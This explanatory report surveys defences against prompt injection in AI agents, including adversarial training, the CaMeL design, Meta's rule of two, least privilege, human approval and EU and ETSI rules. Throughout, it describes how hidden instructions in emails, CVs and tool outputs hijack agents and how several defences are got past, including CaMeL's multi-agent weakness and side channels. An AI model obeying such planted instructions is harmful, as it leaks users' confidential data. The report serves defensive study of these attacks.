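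Training a model to resist prompt injection interferes with ordinary work much less than a strict filter does. Meta SecAlign, which Meta trained this way from Llama 3.3, completed 55.0% of AgentDyn's tasks, slightly more than GPT-4o did with no defence. Attacks against it succeeded 9.0% of the time on AgentDyn, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues consider it the most practical of the ten defences they tested. However, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that adaptive attackers succeeded against it 96% of the time.

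Commercial models have had more of this training, but repeated attempts still raise an attacker's chance of success. The same paper quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. As in the tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose more slowly than it would have if the attempts had been independent.

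A model may also resist an attack for the wrong reason. It might refuse to email a password because emailing passwords looks dangerous, without noticing that the request came from a stranger. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* by giving the adversary random, harmless goals. A model could pass only by recognising that the instruction had no authority. Stronger automated attackers reliably got models to follow such instructions, including models that had looked robust in Gray Swan's Arena, where human red-teamers may be running out of new successful attacks. Forwarding a contract is routine for an assistant, so a model that mainly recognises dangerous-looking requests would give the company little protection.

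### More training attacks, weaker agents

Developers usually collect the attacks for this training with automated red-teaming tools. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology found that larger collections produced less resistant models in three of four setups, according to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026).

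In one test, researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

| Tool that supplied the training attacks | Practice tasks it broke | Successful attacks collected | Test tasks hijacked afterwards, worst case |
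|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

The last column compares 19 hijacked tasks with 11, out of only 40, so the gap of eight could be chance. The researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them, so the percentages describe tasks known to be vulnerable, not normal use. The repetition across setups is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if the size of the collection made no difference, the larger one would do worse in at least three of four setups about 31% of the time.

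The proposed explanation makes the result more believable. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse it everywhere. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but these compare wording, so even a change in capitalization can satisfy them. The model then trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks and learns little about others.

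*AutoPI* (2026) argues that an attacker with one reusable trick can have a high success rate and still produce a thin, repetitive training set. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) studies how attacks become less varied when training rewards attackers only for success, though it uses harmful requests typed by users rather than planted text.

*ToolHazard* (2026), by contrast, shows that a model can learn something general from a limited range of attacks. The experimenters trained Qwen3-8B on three attack strategies and tested it on three others. Attacks using the unfamiliar strategies succeeded 26.9% of the time, down from 37.2%, and the model became more useful on ordinary tasks. Training on all six strategies lowered the rate only slightly further, to 25.5%. The November result is best read as evidence that developers should count different techniques instead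 of successful attacks. It doesn't show that training on attacks is harmful, because Zorz's account compares two trained models and includes no untrained one.

The same researchers built PIPETTE, which sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attack tool for finding new ones. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Standard attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, though attackers who revised their text over around 250 tries still succeeded against up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%, a difference of about three of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. This is a much better tradeoff between security and task completion than the filters offered.

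### CaMeL and the email assistant

Filters and training are both meant to make the model less likely to follow instructions from untrusted sources. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and others published in 2025, assumes that the model will sometimes follow them. It uses two models with different powers and an ordinary program between them.

Suppose an employee types, "Summarise the supplier's latest email and send the summary to the finance director." The email contains a hidden instruction to find a contract and send it to an outside address.

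1. The planning model sees the employee's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch the latest email from the supplier, get a summary of it, look up the finance director's address and send the summary there.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and labels the text with its source and with the people entitled to read it.
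3. A second model reads the email and writes the summary. It has no tools. If it obeys the hidden instruction, all it can do is produce a strange summary.
4. The interpreter attaches the email's labels to the summary, because the summary came from the email.
5. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks it against the company's policy. The address came from the company directory and the finance director may read supplier correspondence, so it sends the message.

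The hidden instruction never reaches the model that writes plans, so the plan has no step that opens the contract, and the contract stays where it is.

Now suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the contract to the address given in the supplier's email. The plan itself sends a confidential file to an address that a stranger may have chosen. The interpreter can use the labels to trace the address to an untrusted email and the contract to a restricted folder, and the policy can block the message or require the employee to confirm it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses an altered recipient address as its example of an attack that these checks are meant to stop.

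### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity as the property that an agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan the program follows, but it can't add one. If the software and labels are correct and the policy is sensible, this guarantee holds however cleverly the adversary writes, because no model judges whether the text is hostile.

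*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Many companies would find this protection worth a seven-point drop in task completion and a nearly tripled bill.

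However, most of AgentDojo's tasks suit this design. For example, an agent can plan "pay the bill in this file" before it opens the file. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn do, and Li and colleagues used them to compare CaMeL with three less rigid designs. Tool Filter chooses the tools that a task needs at the start and removes the others. Progent checks every tool call against rules that a model can update during the task. DRIFT makes a plan in advance but lets a model approve departures from it.

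| Design | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attacks succeeded | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Task completion was measured in runs without an attack. CaMeL's perfect security on AgentDyn is meaningless because an assistant that was switched off would get the same security score. The two benchmarks together show that the loss in task completion depends on the type of work. If four-fifths of the company's requests resembled AgentDojo's and the rest resembled AgentDyn's, CaMeL would complete roughly 0.8 × 77%, or 62%, of them. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different models.

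More capable models seem to lose less performance under the restrictions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent assigns to specialists. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers also had to describe the exact format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes code for data it hasn't seen. A company using CaMeL would have to do this once for each tool.

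The guarantee fails when agents instruct each other. Suppose the company splits its assistant into an agent that searches documents, an agent that sends messages and a coordinator, and protects each with CaMeL. When the coordinator asks the messaging agent to send a summary, it includes the summary in the request. The messaging agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so an instruction hidden in the summary reaches its planning model as trusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with job applicants' details, which the last agent sent to an outside address as well as to the intended recipient. They also proved, under mild assumptions, that any such hierarchy with at least one untrusted source has this weakness.

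The repair sends data between agents through a separate channel that the planning models can't read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the repair. The test used fixed attacks that never succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, so it is better evidence for the older models than for the newest. But every attack that got past the individually protected agents exploited the gap between them, as the theory predicts.

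### What a correct plan can't prevent

CaMeL restricts the assistant's actions, so it does not stop attacks that need no forbidden action. If the supplier's email falsely states that delivery will be a month late, the second model will put the false date in the summary and the assistant will send it to the finance director as planned. An injected instruction could also make that model leave out an important deadline. CaMeL is explicitly not designed to stop attacks that only change text, so the false documents in *PoisonedRAG* would still work.

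An adversary can also choose which branch of a plan the assistant follows. If the employee asks the assistant to alert the director when an email is urgent and file it otherwise, whoever writes the email decides which happens. That does little harm as long as both branches are safe.

Many useful requests give outside text even more influence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* gives the example of reading an email and adding it to the calendar if it is a meeting request. The usual safeguard is to ask the user to approve the action, but an employee may be too tired to check it carefully. The paper calls tasks like this the deepest open problem for out-of-band defenses, and there is still no principled way to tell which of them can be secured.

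The labels can also be wrong from the start. CaMeL treats everything the user types as trusted, so if an employee pastes part of a stranger's email into a request, CaMeL trusts the stranger's words as if the employee had written them. Information can also leak without passing through a labelled value. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such side channels against the system. In one, an adversary makes the program either stop with an error or keep running, depending on private data, so anyone who can see whether it stopped learns something about the data.

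These gaps are much narrower than the original one. An adversary who could have taken any contract in the company can now only mislead the reader, choose between approved actions or extract information slowly. There is still little evidence on how well such designs withstand determined attackers. *AutoDojo* found that rewritten attacks more than doubled the success rate against DRIFT on every model tested, for example from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. DRIFT uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and an adversary can try to manipulate that judge. CaMeL has no such judge, and *AutoDojo* rates it the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

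### Meta's rule of two

A company that can't rebuild its assistant around an interpreter can still decide what to connect it to. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that an agent should have no more than two of three properties in any one session:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

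An agent that needs all three properties should not work without supervision. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property also covers actions such as deleting files or making payments, which do harm without leaking anything.

Meta's main example is an email assistant with the same powers as the company's. The assistant can lose any one of the properties. It could read mail only from trusted senders. It could work without access to private data, though that would make it useless for this job. Or it could read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Restricting how it sends messages suits the company best, since most of the work is reading and drafting.

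The reasoning is sound but limited, and Meta supports the rule with hypothetical designs rather than measurements. Trusted senders can also be unsafe. Alibaba Cloud's official tool, for example, returned instructions aimed at its customers' agents. The rule applies to each session separately, but a false memory from one session could take effect in a later one where the agent has more power, so a company would have to treat stored memories as untrusted input.

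Meta warns that a user may confirm a request without reading it, and that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

### Least privilege and separate identities

Least privilege is the best-tested of the access controls. Progent enforces it by checking each tool call against rules, such as one that allows a payment tool only when the user's task requires a payment. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

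*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model, and added an attack aimed at Progent's rule-writing component. Average results over three runs were:

| Condition | Attacks succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
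| Progent, adapted attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did worse than the standard one, possibly because disguising the request as harmless also made the agent less likely to carry it out. The result may therefore reflect a weak attack more than a strong defence, as the experimenters acknowledge. They work for a company that is building its own tools on this approach. In *AutoDojo*, which used a better attacker, attacks on GPT-4o-mini with Progent succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% without a defence.

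The drop in completed tasks varies even more than the protection. Progent lowered the completion rate by at most 7 percentage points in *AutoDojo*'s tests without an attack, but on AgentDyn it cut GPT-4o's rate from 53.3% to 6.7%. Agents have about 33 tools on average in an AgentDyn task, against 20 in AgentDojo, and need twice as many steps. With that many tools, Progent often set the wrong permissions, and the errors built up until it had blocked almost everything useful. Writing the rules also raised the number of model calls per task about 15-fold in the test with Qwen2.5-7B.

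A company whose assistant does one job can avoid most of this by setting permissions by hand. An agent that sorts problem reports never needs shell access, as Cline concluded after its breach. Teleport's survey results are consistent with these experiments.

Giving each agent its own account is a related control with much less evidence behind it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it is allowed to do there, and advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting. If an agent logs in with an employee's password, the mail server can't distinguish between them. With a separate account, the company can give the agent fewer rights than the employee, see in the logs which of them acted, and cut off one compromised agent without stopping the rest. These benefits follow from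 how accounts work, but none of the benchmarks here measures how many attacks separate accounts prevent.

### Approval, logs and rollback

Most designs refer an action to a person when a rule can't determine whether it is safe. CaMeL does this for risky data flows, Meta's rule does it for agents with all three properties, and Gavish lists user confirmation among Google's fixed defences. The weakness is approval fatigue, people's tendency to stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones.

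At a hypothetical company, 200 employees each approve ten of an AI assistant's actions a day, or 500,000 over 250 working days. If five of those actions are hostile, that is one in 100,000. Suppose the company instead asks for approval only before the assistant sends a file to an address it has never used, and this applies to one action in fifty. The total falls to 10,000, and one in 2,000 is hostile if all five attacks are of that kind. Employees would still approve most requests correctly if they didn't read them, but they would have fewer to read and a clearer idea of what to look for.

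The benchmarks don't measure how often people catch hostile requests, because no people take part in them. In AgentDyn, agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, which lowered the number of tasks they completed, so Li and colleagues told them to finish without asking. That was reasonable for a test of other defences, but it removed the control that many companies rely on. Approval also fails completely if an adversary can give it, as Weizman's browser extension did by clicking the approval buttons. The confirmation has to come through a channel that neither the agent nor a web page can operate.

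Logs and rollback deal with attacks that have already succeeded. A useful log records each action and the document that led to it, since otherwise a theft looks like a trusted assistant sending an email. Rollback restores a system to an earlier state, for example by recovering deleted files from a backup. It would also help with the many agent incidents that involve no attacker.

AgentDojo doesn't measure the benefit of either control, because it checks the state of its simulated world when the task ends and counts the attack as a success even if the owner could have noticed and reversed it an hour later. The case for them therefore rests on reasoning and on long experience with other software. They also suit some losses better than others, since a company can restore a deleted folder but can't recall a contract emailed to a stranger. Holding outgoing messages with confidential attachments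 for a few minutes would give staff or a monitoring program a chance to stop one, but it would also slow email.

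## What standards and laws require, and whether they reduce attacks

Permission checks, approvals and logs depend on decisions that software can't make. A program can stop the company's assistant from opening the contracts folder, but somebody first has to decide that the folder is off limits. Holding outgoing messages for a few minutes helps only if somebody is assigned to check them. Since 2023, governments and standards bodies have published documents on how to make these governance decisions.

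### What the company would have to decide

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published one of the more specific documents, the standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), in 2025. The standard assigns duties to developers, who create or adapt a model; system operators, who put it to use; and data custodians, who control the data. The company with the email assistant has all three roles because it fine-tuned the model, runs the assistant and owns the old correspondence.

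The company would start with an inventory, because it can't set permissions on a tool it hasn't listed. ETSI requires all three groups to list their assets and the connections between them. Here the assets are the model file, the correspondence, the document store, the saved memories, the calendar service and every account the assistant uses. At Cline, the sorting agent and the release job shared a file store. An inventory that recorded this connection might have revealed the route before an attacker used it.

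The company then chooses what the assistant may read and do. ETSI requires that the assistant have only the permissions on other systems that its function needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies are stricter and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice rules out an assistant that reads confidential contracts. The company could deny the assistant access to the contracts or knowingly depart from the advice. The agencies also want people, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval, and they suggest requiring approval before data leaves the network.

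The agencies recommend that an organisation's policies state who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. They describe a payment error that arises from several agents working together, where nobody can tell which component or design choice caused it. An owner at the company would decide whether the calendar service stays connected and would answer outsiders who report flaws. ETSI requires a published policy for receiving such reports. Such a policy might have shortened Cline's 39-day delay.

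Terms for suppliers are harder to arrange. Under the ETSI standard, developers have to tell operators about security threats they can't resolve, and operators have to tell users. A model supplier would therefore have to warn the company about prompt injection, and the company would have to warn its staff. But the company downloaded its model from a public repository and may have nobody to ask. In that case, the standard allows the company to use a poorly documented model if it justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk and adds controls to reduce that risk.

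Before launch, the company would have to test the assistant and repeat evaluations of the downloaded model itself. It would also need an incident plan and a recovery plan, and ETSI requires it to test both. If a contract leaked, the incident plan would determine who suspends the mail account, who finds the email that started the attack and who tells the other party to the contract.

Finally, the company needs a way to stop the assistant. In follow-up advice on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed ways to interrupt or halt agents among the controls organisations may need. Switching off the program isn't enough if its mail credentials still work. When a company retires a system for good, ETSI also requires it to securely delete the associated data and configuration, which for this assistant would include its memories.

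### The main documents and their status

Most of these documents are voluntary. NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework organises risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and covers security as well as other risks, such as unfairness. It helps organisations assign responsibility but sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed.

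NIST's Cyber AI Profile focuses more closely on security. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) released a preliminary draft for comment on 16 December 2025. According to NIST, it covers securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Only the first concerns attacks on AI systems. The profile was still a draft in August 2026, according to the publication page for *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026).

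The main official advice on training data is *AI Data Security*, which CISA, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published in May 2025. It recommends tracking where data came from and using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. These methods do little against text that someone planted in a page before the developer collected it.

The UK government's *Code of practice for the cyber security of AI* is also voluntary. It covers a system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. DSIT (2025), the British technology department, announced the code on 31 January 2025. It planned to submit the text to ETSI as the basis for a global standard and then update the code to match. ETSI published a technical specification that April and adopted a European standard on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw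 any conflicting national standards.

In ETSI's standard, "shall" marks what an organisation must do to conform. The standard creates no legal duty unless a law or contract refers to it. ETSI admits that AI systems will remain riskier than other software even after an organisation applies the controls.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. A certificate is evidence that the organisation has a working process for finding and treating AI risks, but not that its AI assistant would resist an attack sent by email.

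The joint guidance on agents that CISA and its partners released on 1 May 2026 is the most relevant to the assistant. Its recommendations include a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, credentials that expire when a job is done, and an approved list of tools and versions. The agencies concede that relevant standards are immature and that rules designed for people don't always work for agents.

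### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

The European Union goes further by making security against AI-specific attacks a legal requirement. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning (here meaning manipulation of pre-trained components used in training), adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks.

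The paragraph also mentions "model flaws" without explaining the term. It doesn't name prompt injection, but the general duty should cover it, because an injected instruction alters a system's use or outputs.

The duty is flexible because measures have to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and those against the listed attacks apply only "where appropriate". The law therefore doesn't require perfect separation of instructions from data, which theorists doubt is possible. It also sets no maximum attack success rate, so technical standards will largely determine which measures are sufficient.

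The duty falls on the provider, roughly the organisation that develops a high-risk system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Article 2 of the Act also covers providers outside the EU when they put systems on the EU market (text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring (Annex III), or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I).

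An assistant that answers questions about suppliers' terms probably isn't high-risk. The recruiter's system in David C's example, which a candidate attacked with a hidden line in a CV, would be. Article 15(5) would therefore cover only the recruiter's system, although the attack is the same. If the company operates in the EU, it also has a lighter duty under the Act to support its staff's knowledge of AI. Legislators weakened this duty in July 2026 by stating that employers needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

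The same amendments postponed Article 15. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and delayed them. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The legislators postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

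A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is also exempt unless its design changes significantly. A supplier that sells one unit before that date can keep selling others of the same type and model afterwards, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This exemption could discourage some security improvements. For example, a supplier might want to rebuild its hiring tool so that the model that reads CVs can't take any action. If regulators treated that as a significant change, the safer design would have to meet every high-risk duty, while the old one stayed exempt.

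A high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Act's conditions. This spares manufacturers from doing the same work twice. However, this route protects against data poisoning only if they treat poisoned data, and not just ordinary software flaws, as a product risk.

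The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and services will also have to agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will get. The July amendments made breaches punishable by fines. Free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models.

A buyer can also become a provider by turning an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. If the company had bought its assistant and began using it to rank job applicants, the original vendor would have to share documents and disclose known failure modes. The vendor can avoid this by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not put the system to high-risk use. Many vendors will probably do so, which would leave the buyer with all of a provider's duties but little of the information needed to meet them.

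Since August 2025, separate rules have required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for those models and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These rules may make models less likely to be stolen or tampered with, but they don't determine what a customer's assistant can do with a mailbox.

### Duties to report incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. An incident is serious if it leads to harm such as death, major damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights, so a leaked supplier contract would rarely qualify. In practice, the duty probably won't apply until the new dates either, because the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until then.

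Older and broader laws apply to the assistant sooner. If the stolen contract contained personal data, the company might have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours under the General Data Protection Regulation, which, as adopted in 2016, made no exception for leaks that involve AI. The Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. That duty could cover an attack like the one on Cline's users if the product is on the EU market.

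All these duties depend on somebody noticing the incident. The three inference providers in the Dragos test didn't know that attackers were copying prompts, so they had nothing to report. ETSI requires operators to log what systems and users do but only recommends that they analyse the logs, so an operator could conform to the standard without noticing a theft that its logs had recorded.

### Which requirements have evidence behind them

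The table matches the main attack routes with requirements and recommendations from ETSI, the joint guidance and Article 15. The last column draws on the experiments and cases in earlier sections, because neither ETSI nor the agencies cite a measurement of how many attacks their controls prevent.

| Attack route | Control | Who must act | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Check the data; record its source and when it was collected | Developers, with operators and data custodians for the checks | Hashes stop later substitutions, but filters miss well-written poison. Records help to trace poison afterwards |
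| Tampered or backdoored model | Publish hashes; repeat evaluations before use | Developers publish; developers and operators evaluate | A hash reveals a changed file, but not a backdoor its maker planted. Ordinary benchmarks missed backdoors in several experiments |
| Adversarial examples | Appropriate measures under Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk systems | Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee, but only against small changes |
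| Hostile text in emails and documents | Filter inputs; design the system to withstand attacks | Developers and operators | Filters stop many fixed attacks and fail more often against rewritten ones |
| Misuse of the assistant's access | Grant only the permissions it needs; require approval for high-impact actions | Developers and operators | Good for permissions: Progent cut attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, though it blocked much useful work elsewhere. Approval is largely untested |
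| Hostile or compromised tools | Check suppliers; allow only approved tools and versions | Developers and operators | Mixed: an approved list blocks unknown tools, but Alibaba Cloud's official tool would have passed |
| Stolen credentials | Give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials | Developers and operators | Mostly case reports: Cline's surviving long-lived key allowed the unauthorised release |
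| Leaks at a hosting company | Write security requirements into the contract | Developers and operators | Weak on its own: attackers stole some prompts marked for zero retention |
| Shadow AI | Keep an inventory | Developers, operators and data custodians | Surveys show that incidents are common, not how many an inventory prevents |

How binding "must" is depends on the row. Article 15 will be law, ETSI's requirements bind those who claim to follow the standard, and the joint guidance is advice.

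Limits on access have the best evidence, because researchers can switch them on and off in an experiment. Records and inventories are harder to test because they only help people find or repair problems, and their value depends on what those people do next.

### What would show an effect

To measure a rule's effect on attacks, researchers need evidence about the organisations subject to it. An experiment on a permission check doesn't show that requiring the check by law reduces attacks, because companies might already have had it, might install it badly, or might comply only on paper.

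There can't yet be evidence that Article 15 reduces attacks, because nobody has to comply before December 2027. ETSI's standard is only a year old. The surveys of breached organisations found associations between controls and fewer or cheaper incidents, but none tested what happened when a law or standard required those controls. The joint guidance says that gaps in present evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Its recommendations rest on general security experience and on reasoning about how agents work.

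Audits could provide some evidence, depending on what the auditor does. An auditor can test whether a policy works by asking the live assistant to send a marked file to an unknown address, whereas reading the policy only confirms that it exists. An auditor who trusted the management page that misled Cline's staff would have missed the exposed key. ETSI's companion specification on assessing conformity should make audits more consistent, but a system that conforms can still be vulnerable to attack.

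Fewer breaches among certified companies wouldn't prove that certification helped, because companies that seek a certificate probably had better security to begin with. The number of certificates shows only how many organisations adopted a standard.

The July amendments put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or corporate group. The office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines, along with penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company refuses to comply. It must publish its decisions on non-compliance, and these will show which duties companies neglect. However, a small number of fines could mean either that companies obey the law or that the office rarely investigates.

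Before-and-after studies come closest to the question, but they need a lot of companies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly this many in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of companies that suffer an attack without and with the rule. Suppose 5% of companies suffer an AI breach each year and a rule halves that rate. The study would need about 900 companies in each group. Now suppose the study used red-teamers instead of waiting for criminals, and they could steal a planted file from 60% of assistants without the rule and 30% with it. It would then need about 40 in each group. This second study would measure how well the assistants resist attack, but not how often real attackers try.

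Timing also makes it hard to tell whether controls and laws work. Companies often tighten their controls just after a breach, when the next year would probably have had fewer incidents anyway. Models are also changing quickly, so a fall in successful attacks after December 2027 might come from better training rather than from the law.

Researchers could avoid part of this problem by using the exemption for older systems. They could take similar hiring tools first sold shortly before and after the deadline, and attack them all with the same methods in the same month. Only the newer tools would have to meet Article 15. The comparison would be imperfect because suppliers can choose when to launch, and those with the weakest products have the most reason to launch before the deadline.

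### Basic discipline or paperwork

Supporters of rules can point out that many of the failures were elementary. Amazon's overly broad access token and the shell access of Cline's sorting agent could both have been fixed without any scientific advance. A duty to limit and justify permissions would at least have forced someone to ask why the access was there. Market pressure may not be enough, because the people whose data leaks often did not choose the system.

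Standards can also help developers trace poisoned data. ETSI advises developers to record the web address of each scraped page and when they collected it. If researchers later discover that someone bought an expired domain and planted text there, a developer with these records can check whether the text is in its training data. Without them, it might never know. Few developers would keep such records to protect customers unless a rule or a contract required it.

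Critics can reply that companies will produce more paperwork because it is easier to inspect than security. A company can keep logs, for example, without reading them. A small security team that spends time on forms also has less time to remove unnecessary permissions. EU legislators found the compliance burden heavier than they had expected, and in July 2026 they extended the option of simplified technical documentation from small companies to somewhat larger ones.

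Rules also go out of date quickly. The ETSI standard mentions indirect prompt injection once, in its introduction, and has no specific requirement for stored memories or misleading tool descriptions. Article 15's list dates from 2024 and omits prompt injection. In July 2026, EU legislators drew up categories for the bodies that will assess high-risk systems and put agents under "other emerging AI technologies", although companies were already connecting agents to their email and source code.

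This objection is stronger against lists of attacks than against limits on access. A rule that the assistant may use only the permissions it needs still applies when an adversary invents a new kind of hostile text. The complaint about paperwork is harder to answer, because a company can write "least privilege" in a policy without changing any permissions. The remedy is to require results that somebody can test.

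Article 15 probably doesn't apply to the company with the email assistant, but a customer that shares confidential contracts with the company could require such a test as a condition of doing business. Twice a year, a tester would email the assistant instructions to send a marked contract to an unlisted address. The tester would also log in as an employee and try to make the assistant send it. The company would pass only if the assistant never sent the contract.
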